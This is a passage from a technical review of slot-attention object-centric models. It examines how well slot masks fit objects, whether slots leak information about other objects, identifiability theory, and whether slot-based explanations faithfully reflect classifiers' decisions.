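| Method | Pascal, before | Pascal, after | COCO, before | COCO, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging, added to DINOSAUR | 44.0 | 47.8 | 32.3 | 32.9 |
| Merging, added to SPOT | 48.3 | 49.4 | 35.0 | 34.8 |
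| Merging, added to GLASS | 58.9 | not reported | 40.8 | 41.8 |
| MUFASA, added to DINOSAUR | 44.0 | 49.2 | 31.6 | 32.7 |
| MUFASA, added to SPOT | 48.1 | 51.3 | 34.7 | 34.8 |

Both methods help on Pascal, but on the more crowded COCO photographs they add about one point at most.

GLASS with merging has the highest COCO score in the comparison by Chatzisavvas and colleagues, ahead of *QASA*, a 2026 model that adapts the number of slots, at 36.7. On Pascal, GLASS without merging leads with 58.9. Bock and colleagues describe their results as a new state of the art, but their main comparison omits GLASS. *Slot-RAE* also describes GLASS and another model, CODA, as capable of better object discovery.

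An mBO of 41.8 allows large errors. If a mask and an object have the same area and an overlap of 0.418, only about 59% of the mask lies on the object, and the mask misses 41% of the object. Some masks fit much better than this and others much worse, especially on very small objects, where Chatzisavvas and colleagues found the largest remaining gap. The score is also generous because it uses the true outline to choose the best mask for each object, and an inspector has no such outline. Bock and colleagues also report whichever scored higher of the attention masks and the decoder masks, so an inspector may be looking at the worse kind.

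A researcher can't assume that a slot from a crowded photograph holds one object. She has to check the slot's mask first, and even the best slot models draw masks much less accurately than segmentation models do.

### Keeping a slot on the same object in video

In video, a slot also has to stay with its object. Tran and colleagues identify two reasons why slots swap objects. A single vector has to record both an object's changing appearance and its fixed identity. The weighted mean also magnifies small shares, so when an object disappears from view, its slot fills with something else.

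Their model, Dual-State Slot Attention, weakens the update of a slot that is losing the competition. It multiplies each normalised weight by the square root of the slot's original share:

$$\tilde{W}_{i,j} = W_{i,j}\,\sqrt{\text{attn}_{i,j}}$$

If one slot's shares are all a hundred times smaller than another's, its weights are now ten times smaller. The ordinary module would give both slots the same weights.

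The model also gives each slot two vectors. A local state describes the object's appearance in the current frame, and an identity state changes more slowly. Training pushes each slot's identity state to stay similar in the next frame and to differ from those of other slots. This part of the training doesn't update the local state, so the local state can follow changes in appearance.

On real videos from YouTube-VIS, ARI over whole videos rose from 46.0 for the best earlier model to 55.0, and mBO rose from 39.4 to 45.8. Tran and colleagues also measured IDF1, a tracking score out of 100 that is higher when a model keeps the same identity on the same object. It rose from 14.8 for an earlier model, RandSF.Q, to 28.7. Some of the shortfall may come from poorly fitting masks rather than slot swaps, since both lower tracking scores, but an inspector still can't rely on a slot to stay with one object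 throughout a real video.

The improvement was smaller on 53 rendered videos in which an object became completely hidden and then reappeared. On these, the new model had an ARI of 71.3, compared with 69.1 for RandSF.Q.

Slots can be consistent even when their masks fit objects poorly. When Tran and colleagues removed the training term that requires the identity states to rebuild the image features, ARI on MOVi-C rose from 68.6 to 74.4, but mBO, which measures how well the masks fit the objects, fell from 28.9 to 19.2. Someone watching the coloured masks might have found the version without this term more consistent.

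### Errors that a mask shows and errors it hides

Many of these failures are easy to see. An inspector who can recognise the objects can tell from a slot's mask if it covers half a dog, two different animals or a stripe of the image. In video, a swap appears as a sudden change in an object's mask colour. The swap is harder to notice if two similar objects pass behind a wall and their slots change places while both are hidden.

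The usual way of drawing masks also hides uncertainty, because it colours each patch by the slot with the largest share. A patch that two slots divide 0.51 to 0.49 looks the same as one that they divide 0.99 to 0.01. *Does Attention-Guided Masking Really Help Object Discovery in Object-Centric Learning?* (2026) describes a way to find such patches, using the entropy of the shares:

$$H_i = -\sum_j \text{attn}_{i,j}\,\log_2 \text{attn}_{i,j}$$

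The first patch has an entropy of almost 1 bit, and the second has about 0.08 bits. The method uses entropy to choose which patches to hide during training, and an inspector could also display it beside the masks.

*QASA* raises a similar concern about whole slots. It scores each slot by the fraction of the slot's attention that falls on patches where that slot has the largest share. Suppose two slots split the attention on every patch of a dog 0.51 to 0.49 and attend to nothing else. The first slot has the largest share of every patch, so it scores 1 and the second scores 0. The low score reveals a slot that the coloured masks wouldn't show, even though it has nearly half of the attention on the dog.

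Both measures detect when slots compete closely for the same part of the input, so they miss confident mistakes. If one slot captures two people with little competition from other slots, the entropy is low and the slot's quality is high. An inspector can see in a photograph that the mask covers two people, but in a medical scan or a chemical spectrum she may not know where one object ends and the next begins, so she could take the same mistake for a correct result.

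## What a slot's vector holds, mixes in and leaves out

Even if a slot's mask fits the red apple exactly, the slot's vector may include information about other parts of the scene or leave out some of the apple's properties. So sharp masks, like those Mosbach and colleagues found in their robot videos, don't establish what the vector contains.

### How a neighbour gets in under a clean mask

The mixing starts in the encoder. In the four-entry code for red, green, apple and pear, patches on the red apple have the vector (1, 0, 1, 0) and patches on the green pear have (0, 1, 0, 1). Suppose a layer of the encoder replaces each vector with 90% of itself plus 10% of the other object's vector. The apple's patches become (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1). A slot that takes all of the apple's patches and none of the pear's averages these identical vectors, so it also holds (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1). Its mask is perfect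 and a colour probe returns "red", but the two 0.1 entries in its vector encode the green pear.

Slot attention could learn to filter out information about the pear when it turns patches into values, but training does little to encourage this unless that information makes the reconstruction worse.

The attention mask and the decoder mask can also disagree, even though both depend on the same reconstruction error. *Selective Synergistic Learning for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) reports that attention masks in video models tend to be sharp but noisy, while decoder masks are more coherent but blurred at the edges. An earlier method that trained the two to match everywhere still left noise and blur in both. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* tested DINOSAUR on COCO photographs, and its decoder masks scored higher than its attention masks on every measure. Joy and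 colleagues found the reverse for mBO on Pascal, with a different decoder. Neither mask is reliably the better outline, but a large disagreement between them is a warning sign. If the decoder uses a slot to rebuild patches that the slot barely attended to, either the slot got the information through other patches or the decoder filled in the patches without it.

What a slot leaves out depends on the decoder too. *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) points out that a broadcast decoder has no access to the image, so each slot has to store its object's absolute position. A transformer decoder that is given the true earlier patches during training may predict the next patch from those patches and neglect the slots. In that case, good reconstructions are weak evidence that the slots hold the details. *Efficient Object-centric Representation Learning with Pre-trained Geometric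 Prior* (2024) says that transformer decoders let slots interact and do nothing to keep them independent.

Some designs deliberately leave information out of the slot vector. Invariant Slot Attention, which Akan describes, keeps an object's position, scale and rotation separate from its slot vector and passes them to the decoder. Someone who looked for position only in the vector might wrongly conclude that the model had lost it.

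### When slots provably hold one object each

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, worked out conditions under which a model must give each object its own slot. They treat an image $x$ as the output of an unknown function $f$, which draws the scene from a list of numbers for each object:

$$x = f(z_1, \dots, z_K)$$

The lists $z_1$ to $z_K$ are the "true slots", which the model never sees. The function $f$ has to be smooth and reversible, so that the image determines every number in these lists. The objects can be correlated in any way, as coffee cups and tables are. Most earlier proofs of this kind needed statistical assumptions about the hidden numbers, but this one relies on two assumptions about how $f$ renders objects.

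The first is compositionality, which means that at most one true slot affects each pixel. The second, irreducibility, prevents one slot from standing for two unrelated things. Divide an object's pixels into any two groups, $A$ and $B$, and count the independent ways in which each group responds to small changes in the slot's numbers. This count is the rank of a matrix of derivatives. Irreducibility requires that

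$$\text{rank}(A \cup B) < \text{rank}(A) + \text{rank}(B)$$

Suppose an apple's slot has two numbers, one for position and one for redness. Changing either number alters both halves of the apple, so each half can have rank 2. The whole apple also has rank 2, which is less than the halves' sum of 4. If a slot held one number for a cup's colour and one for a spoon's, the cup and the spoon would each have rank 1, and together they would have rank 2, which equals their sum. The cup and the spoon should not count as one object, because neither number affects both.

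Brady and colleagues call a model slot-identifiable if each learned slot is a reversible function of exactly one true slot. The apple's learned slot must then encode the apple's position and redness and nothing about the pear, but it can use any format, however hard to read.

Their main theorem is that a model has this property if the scenes satisfy both assumptions, the model loses no information about the image, and its own decoder is compositional. In the proof, the learned slots have as many numbers in total as the true ones. The parts of an apple share information, so storing them in separate slots takes more numbers than storing the apple in one. If one learned slot covered pixels from both the apple and the pear, the slots wouldn't have enough numbers for the whole scene unless several of them drew the same pixel, which a compositional decoder doesn't allow.

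To measure how far a decoder is from compositional, they define the compositional contrast:

$$C = \sum_{n} \sum_{j<k} \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_j} \right\rVert \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_k} \right\rVert$$

The contrast is a sum over pixels and pairs of slots. Each term multiplies how strongly a pixel responds to a small change in one slot by how strongly it responds to a small change in the other. A pixel that responds to two slots with strengths 3 and 0 adds nothing to the total, while one with strengths 2 and 1 adds 2. The contrast is zero only if no pixel responds to more than one slot. Brady and colleagues trained 180 small networks on artificial data that fitted their assumptions, and the networks with both low reconstruction error and low contrast recovered the true slots.

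### Scoring what one slot reveals about another object

The slot identifiability score tests for leakage directly. It starts with two predictions of the objects' true properties. One uses the slot that best matches each object and gives a score $S_1$. The other uses the next-best pairing of slots and objects, and its score $S_2$ shows how much slots reveal about objects they should not contain. On images, even perfect slots can get an $S_2$ above zero by accident, so Brady and colleagues measure this baseline, $G$, on the true slots and correct for it:

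$$\text{SIS} = \frac{S_1 - G}{1 - G} - \max\left(\frac{S_2 - G}{1 - G},\ 0\right)$$

With $S_1$ = 0.95, $S_2$ = 0.30 and $G$ = 0.10, the score is 0.94 − 0.22 = 0.72. Without the leakage, it would be 0.94.

They applied the score to slot attention, MONet and a simpler autoencoder, all trained on images of two to four coloured shapes. Scores generally rose as reconstruction error and contrast fell, as the theory predicts. But the corrected $S_2$ stayed above zero in all three kinds of model, even when each slot represented its own object well, and it depended only weakly on the contrast.

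Brady and colleagues suspect that the slots were too large. Each shape had five properties but each slot had 16 numbers, which violates the theorem's condition on slot size. A slot could store another shape's colour in a spare number that the decoder ignores. The masks and decoded pictures would not show the leak, and the contrast could even be zero. A policy or language model that reads the slots could still use the leaked colour, and deleting the other shape's slot would not remove that colour.

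I think this is the strongest evidence that a slot can also hold information about other objects, although it comes from very simple images. It is consistent with Dittadi and colleagues' finding that changing one object barely affected predictions about the others. Their test shows that the apple's slot still describes the apple when the pear changes, which can be true even if the slot also describes the pear.

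The score would be hard to use on photographs because it requires the true properties of every object, and those properties are often correlated. If cups usually stand on tables, you can still predict something about the table from a slot that holds only a cup. Brady and colleagues dropped $S_2$ for their correlated data for this reason. Some of the same researchers later found the score inconsistent on CLEVR and suspected that the matching of slots to objects was unstable.

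*Slot Contrastive Networks* (2020) proposed an earlier pair of scores. Linear probes predict each object's coordinates from all the slots joined together, and the sizes of the probes' weights show how much each slot contributes. One score is higher when fewer slots contribute to predicting an object's coordinates, and the other is higher when each slot contributes to fewer objects. These scores can miss leakage between slots because a probe can give no weight to a second copy of the same information.

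### Reflections, shadows and new combinations

Real images break compositionality when two objects affect the same pixels. This happens with shadows, glass and reflections, such as a cylinder reflected in a metal cube, and along the border where one object partly hides another. Brady and colleagues acknowledge the problems with reflection, translucency and occlusion. They also note that swapping two true slots usually leaves the image unchanged, and in those cases it's impossible to tell from the image which slot is which.

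Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, relaxed the theory to let objects interact, provided that the parts of one object interact in more complex ways than different objects do. At the simplest level, two objects never affect the same pixel. At the second, both can affect it, but their effects add up. At the third, one object can change how strongly the other affects the pixel, as when a cylinder's brightness multiplies the colour of its reflection. They proved that slots can separate objects at all three levels, given further technical conditions.

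They also measured how trained decoders use slots. For the first score, they assigned each pixel to the slot that influences it most and compared the resulting map with the true objects, much as ARI does for masks. The second score is the dominant slot's share of the influence on a pixel, averaged over pixels. Both scores are out of 100. "Sprites" are flat shapes that rarely overlap.

| Encoder and decoder | Sprites, map | Sprites, share | CLEVR, map | CLEVR, share |
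| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slot attention, broadcast decoder | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Slot attention, transformer decoder | 90.1 | 73.6 | 95.4 | 63.1 |
| Transformer for both | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Transformer for both, with two penalties | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |

On CLEVR, the two slot attention models would produce almost equally good coloured maps. With the transformer decoder, however, slots other than the one assigned to a pixel had, on average, more than a third of the influence on it. Editing one slot in that model would probably change other parts of the image too.

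A higher share isn't always better. The broadcast decoder scored 95.3 partly because it didn't draw reflections, which the transformer with penalties did draw. If the cylinder turns red, its reflection in the cube should turn red too. For that to happen, either the cube's slot must store some of the cylinder's colour or the decoder must combine the two slots. So it isn't clear what "nothing else" should mean for reflective objects.

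One penalty discourages pixels from attending to several slots, and the other is the VAE penalty on unnecessary information. On CLEVR, the VAE penalty alone raised the share from 54.8 to 80.3, while the share was 51.6 with the attention penalty alone, which fits the earlier suspicion about spare room. But both scores depend only on the decoder, so they can't detect leaked information that the decoder ignores.

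In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) addressed a different assumption, that training covers every combination of objects. They trained slot attention on images of two shapes. Each shape's properties varied over their full range, but the images included only some combinations of the two shapes. The table shows how well each slot predicted its object's properties and how well the model rebuilt the images, where 1 is perfect.

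| Model | Properties, familiar | Properties, new | Image, familiar | Image, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slot attention | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| With separate masks | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| With separate masks and swap training | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| With both, and fixed starting slots | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The usual decoder applies a softmax to the masks, so changing one slot can alter how the decoder draws another. Separate masks remove this interaction but helped little on their own. Swap training helped more. It combines slots from two images, decodes them into a new image, encodes that image again, and penalises any difference between the original and re-encoded slots.

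Someone who had checked the slots only on familiar scenes would have trusted them too much on new ones. Even a score of 0.99 doesn't rule out leakage, because Wiedemer and colleagues did not subtract what each slot revealed about the other object.

### Deleting and decoding single slots

One way to look for leakage is to delete the pear's slot and check whether any trace of the pear remains. Chatzisavvas and colleagues point out that setting a slot to zero doesn't remove it from a decoder that uses attention. If a patch scores 2 with the apple's slot and 0 with the zeroed slot, the softmax still gives the zeroed slot a weight of $1/(e^2 + 1)$, or about 0.12. They therefore exclude removed slots from the softmax.

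In *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment*, Nguyen, Takida and colleagues (2026) decoded individual slots from Stable-LSD, a slot model with a pretrained diffusion decoder. The model could rebuild a scene from all its slots but produced distorted or meaningless pictures from single ones. Nguyen and colleagues call this slot entanglement and take it as a sign that the slots depend on one another.

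Their own model, CODA, adds 77 "register" vectors that the decoder can attend to when part of the picture matches no slot well, instead of spreading its attention over unrelated slots. The registers are the same for every image, so unlike the extra vector for background and lighting in Akan's model, they can't give the decoder information about a particular image that bypasses the slots. CODA also trains the slots to make denoising harder when they are paired with the wrong image. With these changes, the decoder produced recognisable pictures of objects from single slots.

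But a bad picture from one slot doesn't prove that the slot's contents are mixed. Stable-LSD's decoder normally receives a full set of slots, so a single slot is an unfamiliar input. The registers may have improved the pictures mainly by making the decoder work better with fewer slots.

None of these studies deletes slots one at a time and measures what the remaining slots reveal about the missing object. This would be fairly simple to test on rendered scenes. A researcher could delete the pear's slot, train one probe to predict the pear's colour from the remaining slots, and train another to predict it from the true properties of the remaining objects. If the first probe were more accurate, that would suggest that information about the pear had leaked into the other slots, since the second probe's inputs already include anything that correlations between objects could reveal.

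### What seven slots lose

Although leakage adds unwanted information to individual slots, the bottleneck can still leave the full set with too little information about the image. Krishnakant Singh, Simone Schaub-Meyer and Stefan Roth measured this in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* by using slots as a language model's only visual input. A small network converts each slot into a vector that the language model can read in place of a word. They first trained only this network on 558,000 examples, then trained both it and the language model on 665,000 examples of instructions and questions about images. They then ran standard tests on the combined system without further training.

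The table gives accuracy in percent with Phi-2, a small language model. The slots come from DINOSAURv2, a version of DINOSAUR built on DINOv2. The comparison uses DINOv2's patch vectors directly. With "no image", random noise replaces the visual input. The last column gives the share of the patches' improvement over "no image" that remains with seven slots.

| Test | No image | 7 slots | 196 patches | Improvement kept |
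| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GQA (questions about photographs) | 38.2 | 53.2 | 57.8 | 77% |
| VQAv2 (questions about photographs) | 44.7 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 72% |
| POPE (is a given object present?) | 64.9 | 81.8 | 82.0 | 99% |
| SugarCrepe (true or altered caption?) | 49.4 | 76.0 | 82.1 | 81% |
| OOD-CV (unusual textures and backgrounds) | 51.0 | 53.9 | 58.0 | 42% |
| NaturalBench (answers that change with the image) | 0.4 | 3.4 | 8.4 | 37% |

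Seven slots preserve nearly everything the language model needs to tell whether an object is present. They do much worse on NaturalBench, which requires a model to match properties to objects and recognise relations between them, even though the main purpose of slots is to keep properties with the right object.

Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth call most slot models competitive with DINOv2 on OOD-CV. The scores are close, but a system that sees no image already gets 51.0. The same slots kept 77% of the improvement over that baseline when paired with a larger language model, Qwen2-7B, so the result also depends on how well the language model uses them. On questions such as how many objects there would be if two were added, the best slot model beat DINOv2's patches with Phi-2 (39.1 against 37.0) but not with Qwen2-7B (42.3 against 45.7).

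The main comparison doesn't include another method that reduces an image to seven vectors, so some of the loss may come from using so few vectors, whatever they contain.

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) reports results more favourable to slots. It tests models on questions about rendered scenes with unseen combinations of object properties. Slot-based models did better in the harder settings. Ordinary patch features did better only in easier ones, and usually needed much more computation in the model that answered the questions. Slots also needed fewer training images, and patch features caught up only when the data was plentiful and varied enough. Both results could hold if slots discard information but make what remains easier to use. The language models had hundreds of thousands of training examples, which would favour patch features.

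### Better masks, similar contents

Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth found a rank correlation of −0.2 between mask overlap on COCO and accuracy on VQAv2 across four models. The correlation should be positive if masks are a good guide to what slots contain. However, the result depends heavily on FT-DINOSAUR, which had the best masks and the lowest accuracy. The other three models rank in the same order on both measures. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning FT-DINOSAUR's encoder on a fairly small set of images made its features less general.

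Mask quality predicts accuracy poorly in a second comparison, which covers eight models on a version of GQA with object masks. The paper reports weak positive correlations of 0.35 with Phi-2 and 0.50 with Qwen2-7B, but the scores in its table give correlations of about −0.26 and −0.29.

Changing one model's training target gives clearer evidence. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth started with Stable-LSD, which rebuilds images, and trained it to rebuild DINOv2 features as well. They then added a third target, a simple summary of edge directions in each patch.

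| Training target | Mask overlap | GQA | VQAv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image | 47.9 | 51.5 | 62.1 |
| Image and DINOv2 features | 55.8 | 52.2 | 61.4 |
| Image, DINOv2 features and edges | 56.9 | 53.9 | 65.6 |

Adding DINOv2 features improved the masks by almost eight points, but accuracy rose only slightly on GQA and fell slightly on VQAv2. Adding an edge target barely changed the masks, yet accuracy on VQAv2 rose by more than four points. The edge target seems to have made the slots store useful details that their masks don't show.

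### Did the right slot supply the answer?

To check whether correct answers come from the right slots, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth designed a score called attribution-aware grounded accuracy (AwGA). For each question:

1. They calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each slot.
2. They select the most influential slots, as many as there are objects relevant to the question.
3. They measure how well the combined masks of these slots overlap the relevant objects.
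4. They count the overlap if the answer is correct and zero if it is wrong.

The score is the average over all questions. An older measure, grounded accuracy, also multiplies correctness by mask overlap but ignores which slots influenced the answer. These are the results with Phi-2, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy | Grounded accuracy | AwGA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOSAURv2 | 66.3 | 32.4 | 11.9 |
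| FT-DINOSAUR | 61.1 | 33.9 | 13.3 |
| SPOT | 64.1 | 38.5 | 12.8 |
| Stable-LSD | 64.6 | 31.5 | 11.5 |
| Stable-LSD with all three targets | 67.6 | 39.2 | 13.9 |

Dividing AwGA by accuracy gives the average overlap for correct answers. For DINOSAURv2 this average is 18%, compared with 49% for grounded accuracy. So the slots that most influenced a correct answer often had masks that fit the relevant objects poorly.

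Leakage could cause this, because a slot can supply the apple's colour without covering the apple. An object spread over several slots could also cause it, since the score selects only one slot per object. The sensitivity measure may also pick the wrong slots. When the researchers replaced it with another common method, integrated gradients, the models ranked similarly but scored about a third lower. The table has no score for slots chosen at random, so it is hard to judge how bad 12% is.

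## Do slots show why a model decided as it did?

A mask shows what a slot covers, and a probe can show which properties its vector contains, but neither shows whether the rest of the model used that slot. Suppose two classifiers receive slots from the same frozen encoder, and one class requires a large cube and a large cylinder. The first classifier checks for both objects. The second checks only for the cube, because that was enough in training. For any image, both classifiers have the same slots, masks and probe results. To tell them apart, an inspector has to remove the cylinder's slot and see which classifier's answer changes.

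*Concept-Centric Transformers* (Hong, Park and Pavlic, 2023) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how closely it reflects the way the model reached its decision, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. A sharp mask on the cylinder makes it plausible that the second classifier used the cylinder, but the classifier did not use it. Much of the evidence for interpretable slots concerns plausibility. For example, *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game* (2022) calls its agents' policies interpretable because their attention patterns matched the researchers' intuitions about the game.

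### One slot per class

Some researchers build the explanation into the classifier, so that the model has to compute its answer from the slots that people look at. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *SCOUTER*, replace the last layer of an image classifier with a version of slot attention that has one slot for each class. Each slot gives every location in the image a weight between 0 and 1, collects a weighted sum of the feature vectors, and repeats this for three rounds. The score for class $l$ is the sum of all the numbers that its slot collects in the last round:

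$$\text{score}_l = \sum_i a_{l,i}\, m_i$$

Here $a_{l,i}$ is the slot's weight at location $i$, and $m_i$ is the sum of the numbers in that location's feature vector. The heat map shows the weights $a_{l,i}$.

SCOUTER's slots are not exchangeable, because swapping the slots for "hen" and "shark" would swap the two predictions. They also don't compete, because a sigmoid weights each slot separately, so one location can support several classes or none. Two hens in a photograph share one slot, and a photograph of a single hen still produces a slot for every other class. SCOUTER is therefore weak evidence about slots that stand for objects.

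The formula is exact, but the heat map shows only the weights and leaves out $m_i$. A location with a weight of 0.9 and an $m_i$ of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score. One with a weight of 0.3 and an $m_i$ of 2 adds 0.6, yet it looks only a third as bright. The map also doesn't show why the slot gave a location a high weight. That depends on two other networks and on what the slot collected from the whole image in earlier rounds.

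Li, Wang and colleagues tested the maps on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured how much of each map's weight fell inside a box around the object. They also added or deleted pixels in order of weight and tracked the model's accuracy. If a map marks what the model relies on, accuracy should rise quickly when the marked pixels are added and fall quickly when they are deleted. The other three methods in the table explain an ordinary classifier after training. A penalty on the total weight controls the size of SCOUTER's maps.

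| Method | Weight inside the box | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.776 | 0.719 | 0.502 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.894 | 0.712 | 0.521 |
| I-GOS | 0.847 | 0.684 | 0.302 |
| SCOUTER, medium penalty | 0.849 | 0.765 | 0.142 |
| SCOUTER, large penalty | 0.926 | 0.765 | 0.271 |

The deletion test is better evidence than a picture because it changes the input and checks the output. But it changes pixels, not slots, and the rows come from different models, so SCOUTER's low deletion scores could partly mean that its predictions are easier to disrupt. The two SCOUTER rows are a fairer comparison. The larger penalty gave maps that fitted the objects better, but deleting the pixels they marked disrupted the predictions less, so the map that looks most accurate may not best show what the model relied on.

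SCOUTER was almost as accurate as an ordinary classifier with the same backbone (79.9% against 80.8%), but its training became unstable with more than 100 classes. Li, Wang and colleagues also used SCOUTER to detect glaucoma in photographs of the eye. Doctors confirmed that the places it marked made clinical sense, but this doesn't show that the model would have changed its diagnosis without those places.

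### Adding up concept slots

Hong and colleagues keep the competition between slots. Their model fills a set of "concept slots" by slot attention, and the image's feature vectors then attend to these slots. The relevance of slot $c$, written $\gamma_c$, is the average attention it receives. The score for class $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_c \gamma_c\, \beta_{c,i}$$

where $\beta_{c,i}$ measures how strongly the content of slot $c$ counts for that class. Hong and colleagues call the resulting explanations faithful by design, because the contributions of the slots add up to the score.

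This guarantee is limited, because a slot's contribution is not the same as the effect of removing it. Suppose a feature vector attends to two slots with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their $\beta$ values for "cormorant" are 2 and −1. The contributions are 1.2 and −0.4, so the score is 0.8. Removing the second slot raises the score to 2, not just by the 0.4 that slot had subtracted, because the attention weights add up to one and the first slot's weight rises to 1.

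The concept slots also don't have to correspond to parts of the image. One test uses CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, which belong to 20 larger groups. The module's input in this test is a single vector for the whole image, so the weighted mean gives every slot the same update, and the slots can differ only because they started out different. The model uses them more like a list of categories than like containers for objects.

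On this dataset, the 100 classes serve as the concepts and the model has to name the group. The best version got the group right in 93.0% of images and the concept right in 83.4%. So in at least 9.6% of images, it named the right group but had the wrong main concept. An earlier model in the comparison mistook a boy for a baby and still answered "people". If that model did rely on "baby", its explanation was wrong about the photograph but accurately showed how the model decided, and this is the kind of error that people inspecting a model most need to see.

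High accuracy doesn't show that the concepts are right either. On photographs of 200 bird species, the model reached 91.2% accuracy when experts' labels guided its attention to named features, and 90.9% without those labels.

### Two players choosing slots

Teoh, Glocker and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration*, return to slots that hold objects. Their system, OCEAN, fills the slots by ordinary slot attention. Two networks, called players, then take turns:

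1. A player picks a slot and names a class.
2. Each player adds the chosen slot to its memory and updates its prediction, using only the slots chosen so far.
3. The game ends when both players name the same class with more than 70% confidence, or when they run out of turns.

The players share a reward for confidence in the correct class, so they cooperate instead of arguing opposite sides. The explanation is the sequence of slots they choose, typically two to four.

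The table gives accuracy in percent. It includes CLEVR-Hans3, the dataset with the misleading gray cubes, and a version with seven classes.

| Test images | Convolutional network | Classifier using all slots | OCEAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLEVR-Hans3, same bias as in training | 93.1 | 86.6 | 78.5 |
| CLEVR-Hans3, without the bias | 60.9 | 85.6 | 52.6 |
| CLEVR-Hans7, same bias as in training | 90.3 | 86.7 | 77.6 |
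| CLEVR-Hans7, without the bias | 83.5 | 86.7 | 70.2 |
| Multi-dSprites | 83.2 | 92.7 | 79.8 |

OCEAN was the least accurate in every row. Teoh and colleagues blame the players' partial view of the scene, overfitting, and slots that mix colour, size and shape. Mixed slots can't be the whole reason, because the classifier that used all the slots lost only one point on the CLEVR-Hans3 images without the bias. On those same images, the players agreed 97.1% of the time but were right only 52.6% of the time, so their agreement was no sign of a correct answer.

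The sequences can still expose a fault. *Object-Centric Explananda via Agent Negotiation* (Teoh, 2025), the thesis behind the system, shows a game in which the players settled on a class after choosing only a large gray cube, although the class also requires a large cylinder. The drop in accuracy on cubes of other colours is consistent with the players relying on the gray cube. In the shortcut experiment with the Neural Concept Binder, researchers went further by removing the symbols for gray and retraining the classifier, after which accuracy improved.

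OCEAN comes closer than the other designs to showing everything behind a prediction, because its classifiers receive only the chosen slots. But other information can still get through, because the network that picks the slots has access to all of them and the classifiers also receive the number of each chosen slot. A player could therefore signal something about an unchosen object by picking slot 3 instead of slot 5, and training would reward this if it helped. Researchers could test for this by shuffling the slot numbers and checking whether the predictions change.

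The other way is through the slots' contents, and Teoh observed this failure. When he trained slot attention directly on the classification error as well as on reconstruction, slots that covered no object came to hold enough information to identify the class. The players could then succeed without choosing any object, and a person looking at their choices would have learned nothing. The final version trains the two parts in alternation, and trains slot attention only on its reconstruction error and a scaled reward. With this change, fewer than 5% of the players' choices on CLEVR-Hans were empty slots, but about 22% still were on Multi-dSprites. The reconstructed objects looked the same as before, which suggests the masks are still sound but can't rule out hidden information in the slots.

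### Asking people

Teoh and colleagues also ran a survey aimed at students and researchers with some background in computer science. Teoh's friends were among the participants. The researchers don't report how many people took part, but if each person made one guess per method and dataset, the smallest group that fits the reported percentages is 26.

Participants saw an explanation and guessed which class the model had predicted. They then rated six statements from 1 to 5, including that the explanation was easy to interpret and that it would help them spot errors or biases. The survey compared OCEAN with Grad-CAM and two other methods that mark influential regions, LIME and Gradient SHAP. It applied Grad-CAM to both a convolutional network and a classifier that received slots.

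| Explanation | Correct guesses, Multi-dSprites (%) | Correct guesses, CLEVR-Hans7 (%) | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OCEAN | 100 | 100 | 4.5 |
| LIME, convolutional network | 92 | 100 | 4.0 |
| Grad-CAM, convolutional network | 73 | 96 | 3.8 |
| Gradient SHAP, convolutional network | 65 | 100 | 3.4 |
| Grad-CAM, slots | 85 | 81 | 3.2 |

People liked OCEAN's explanations best, but the ratings measure plausibility. The guesses come closer to measuring whether people understood the model, since they were guessing the model's prediction. However, when the model is right, someone who knows what defines each class can guess its prediction from the objects alone. Each method was also shown with different images, and Teoh gives the guesses little weight because some images are easier than others. If there were 26 participants, the gap between 85% and 73% is three people.

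The two Grad-CAM rows come closest to comparing slots with distributed features, and the slot version was rated lower. This is not good evidence against slots, because the underlying models differed and so did the displays. The convolutional version drew a coloured heat map over the image, while the slot version blanked out the less important slots. But OCEAN's high rating can't be credited to slots alone, since another slot-based display was rated lowest. OCEAN may have been rated higher because it showed the chosen objects one at a time.

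### Slots that carry information about actions

Control tasks offer a stricter test than ratings, because a robot either succeeds or fails. In *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning*, a probe ranked slots by how well they predicted an agent's actions, and policies trained on low-ranked slots failed completely. The researchers trained a separate policy for each selection of slots, so the result shows which slots contain enough information to act on, but not which ones a single policy would use if it had them all.

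The top-ranked slot also did not always isolate one object. In the tasks with a robot arm, the model put the arm, the tool and the target into one slot, even when it had more slots than there were objects, so the top-ranked slot could not show whether the policy was following the hammer or the arm. The researchers attribute this grouping to a lack of variety in the training videos, which did little to push the model to separate things that move together.

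The slots helped the policies ignore distractions. When moving videos replaced the background, an existing method lost much of its performance, and using the selected slots recovered about half of the loss. A variant that kept only the pixels under the selected slots' masks did equally well, so in this setting the benefit may have come mainly from identifying the relevant parts of the image. When the camera and colours changed too, the slot vectors recovered 52% of the loss, compared with 26% for the pixel variant.

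### What a robot's masks leave open

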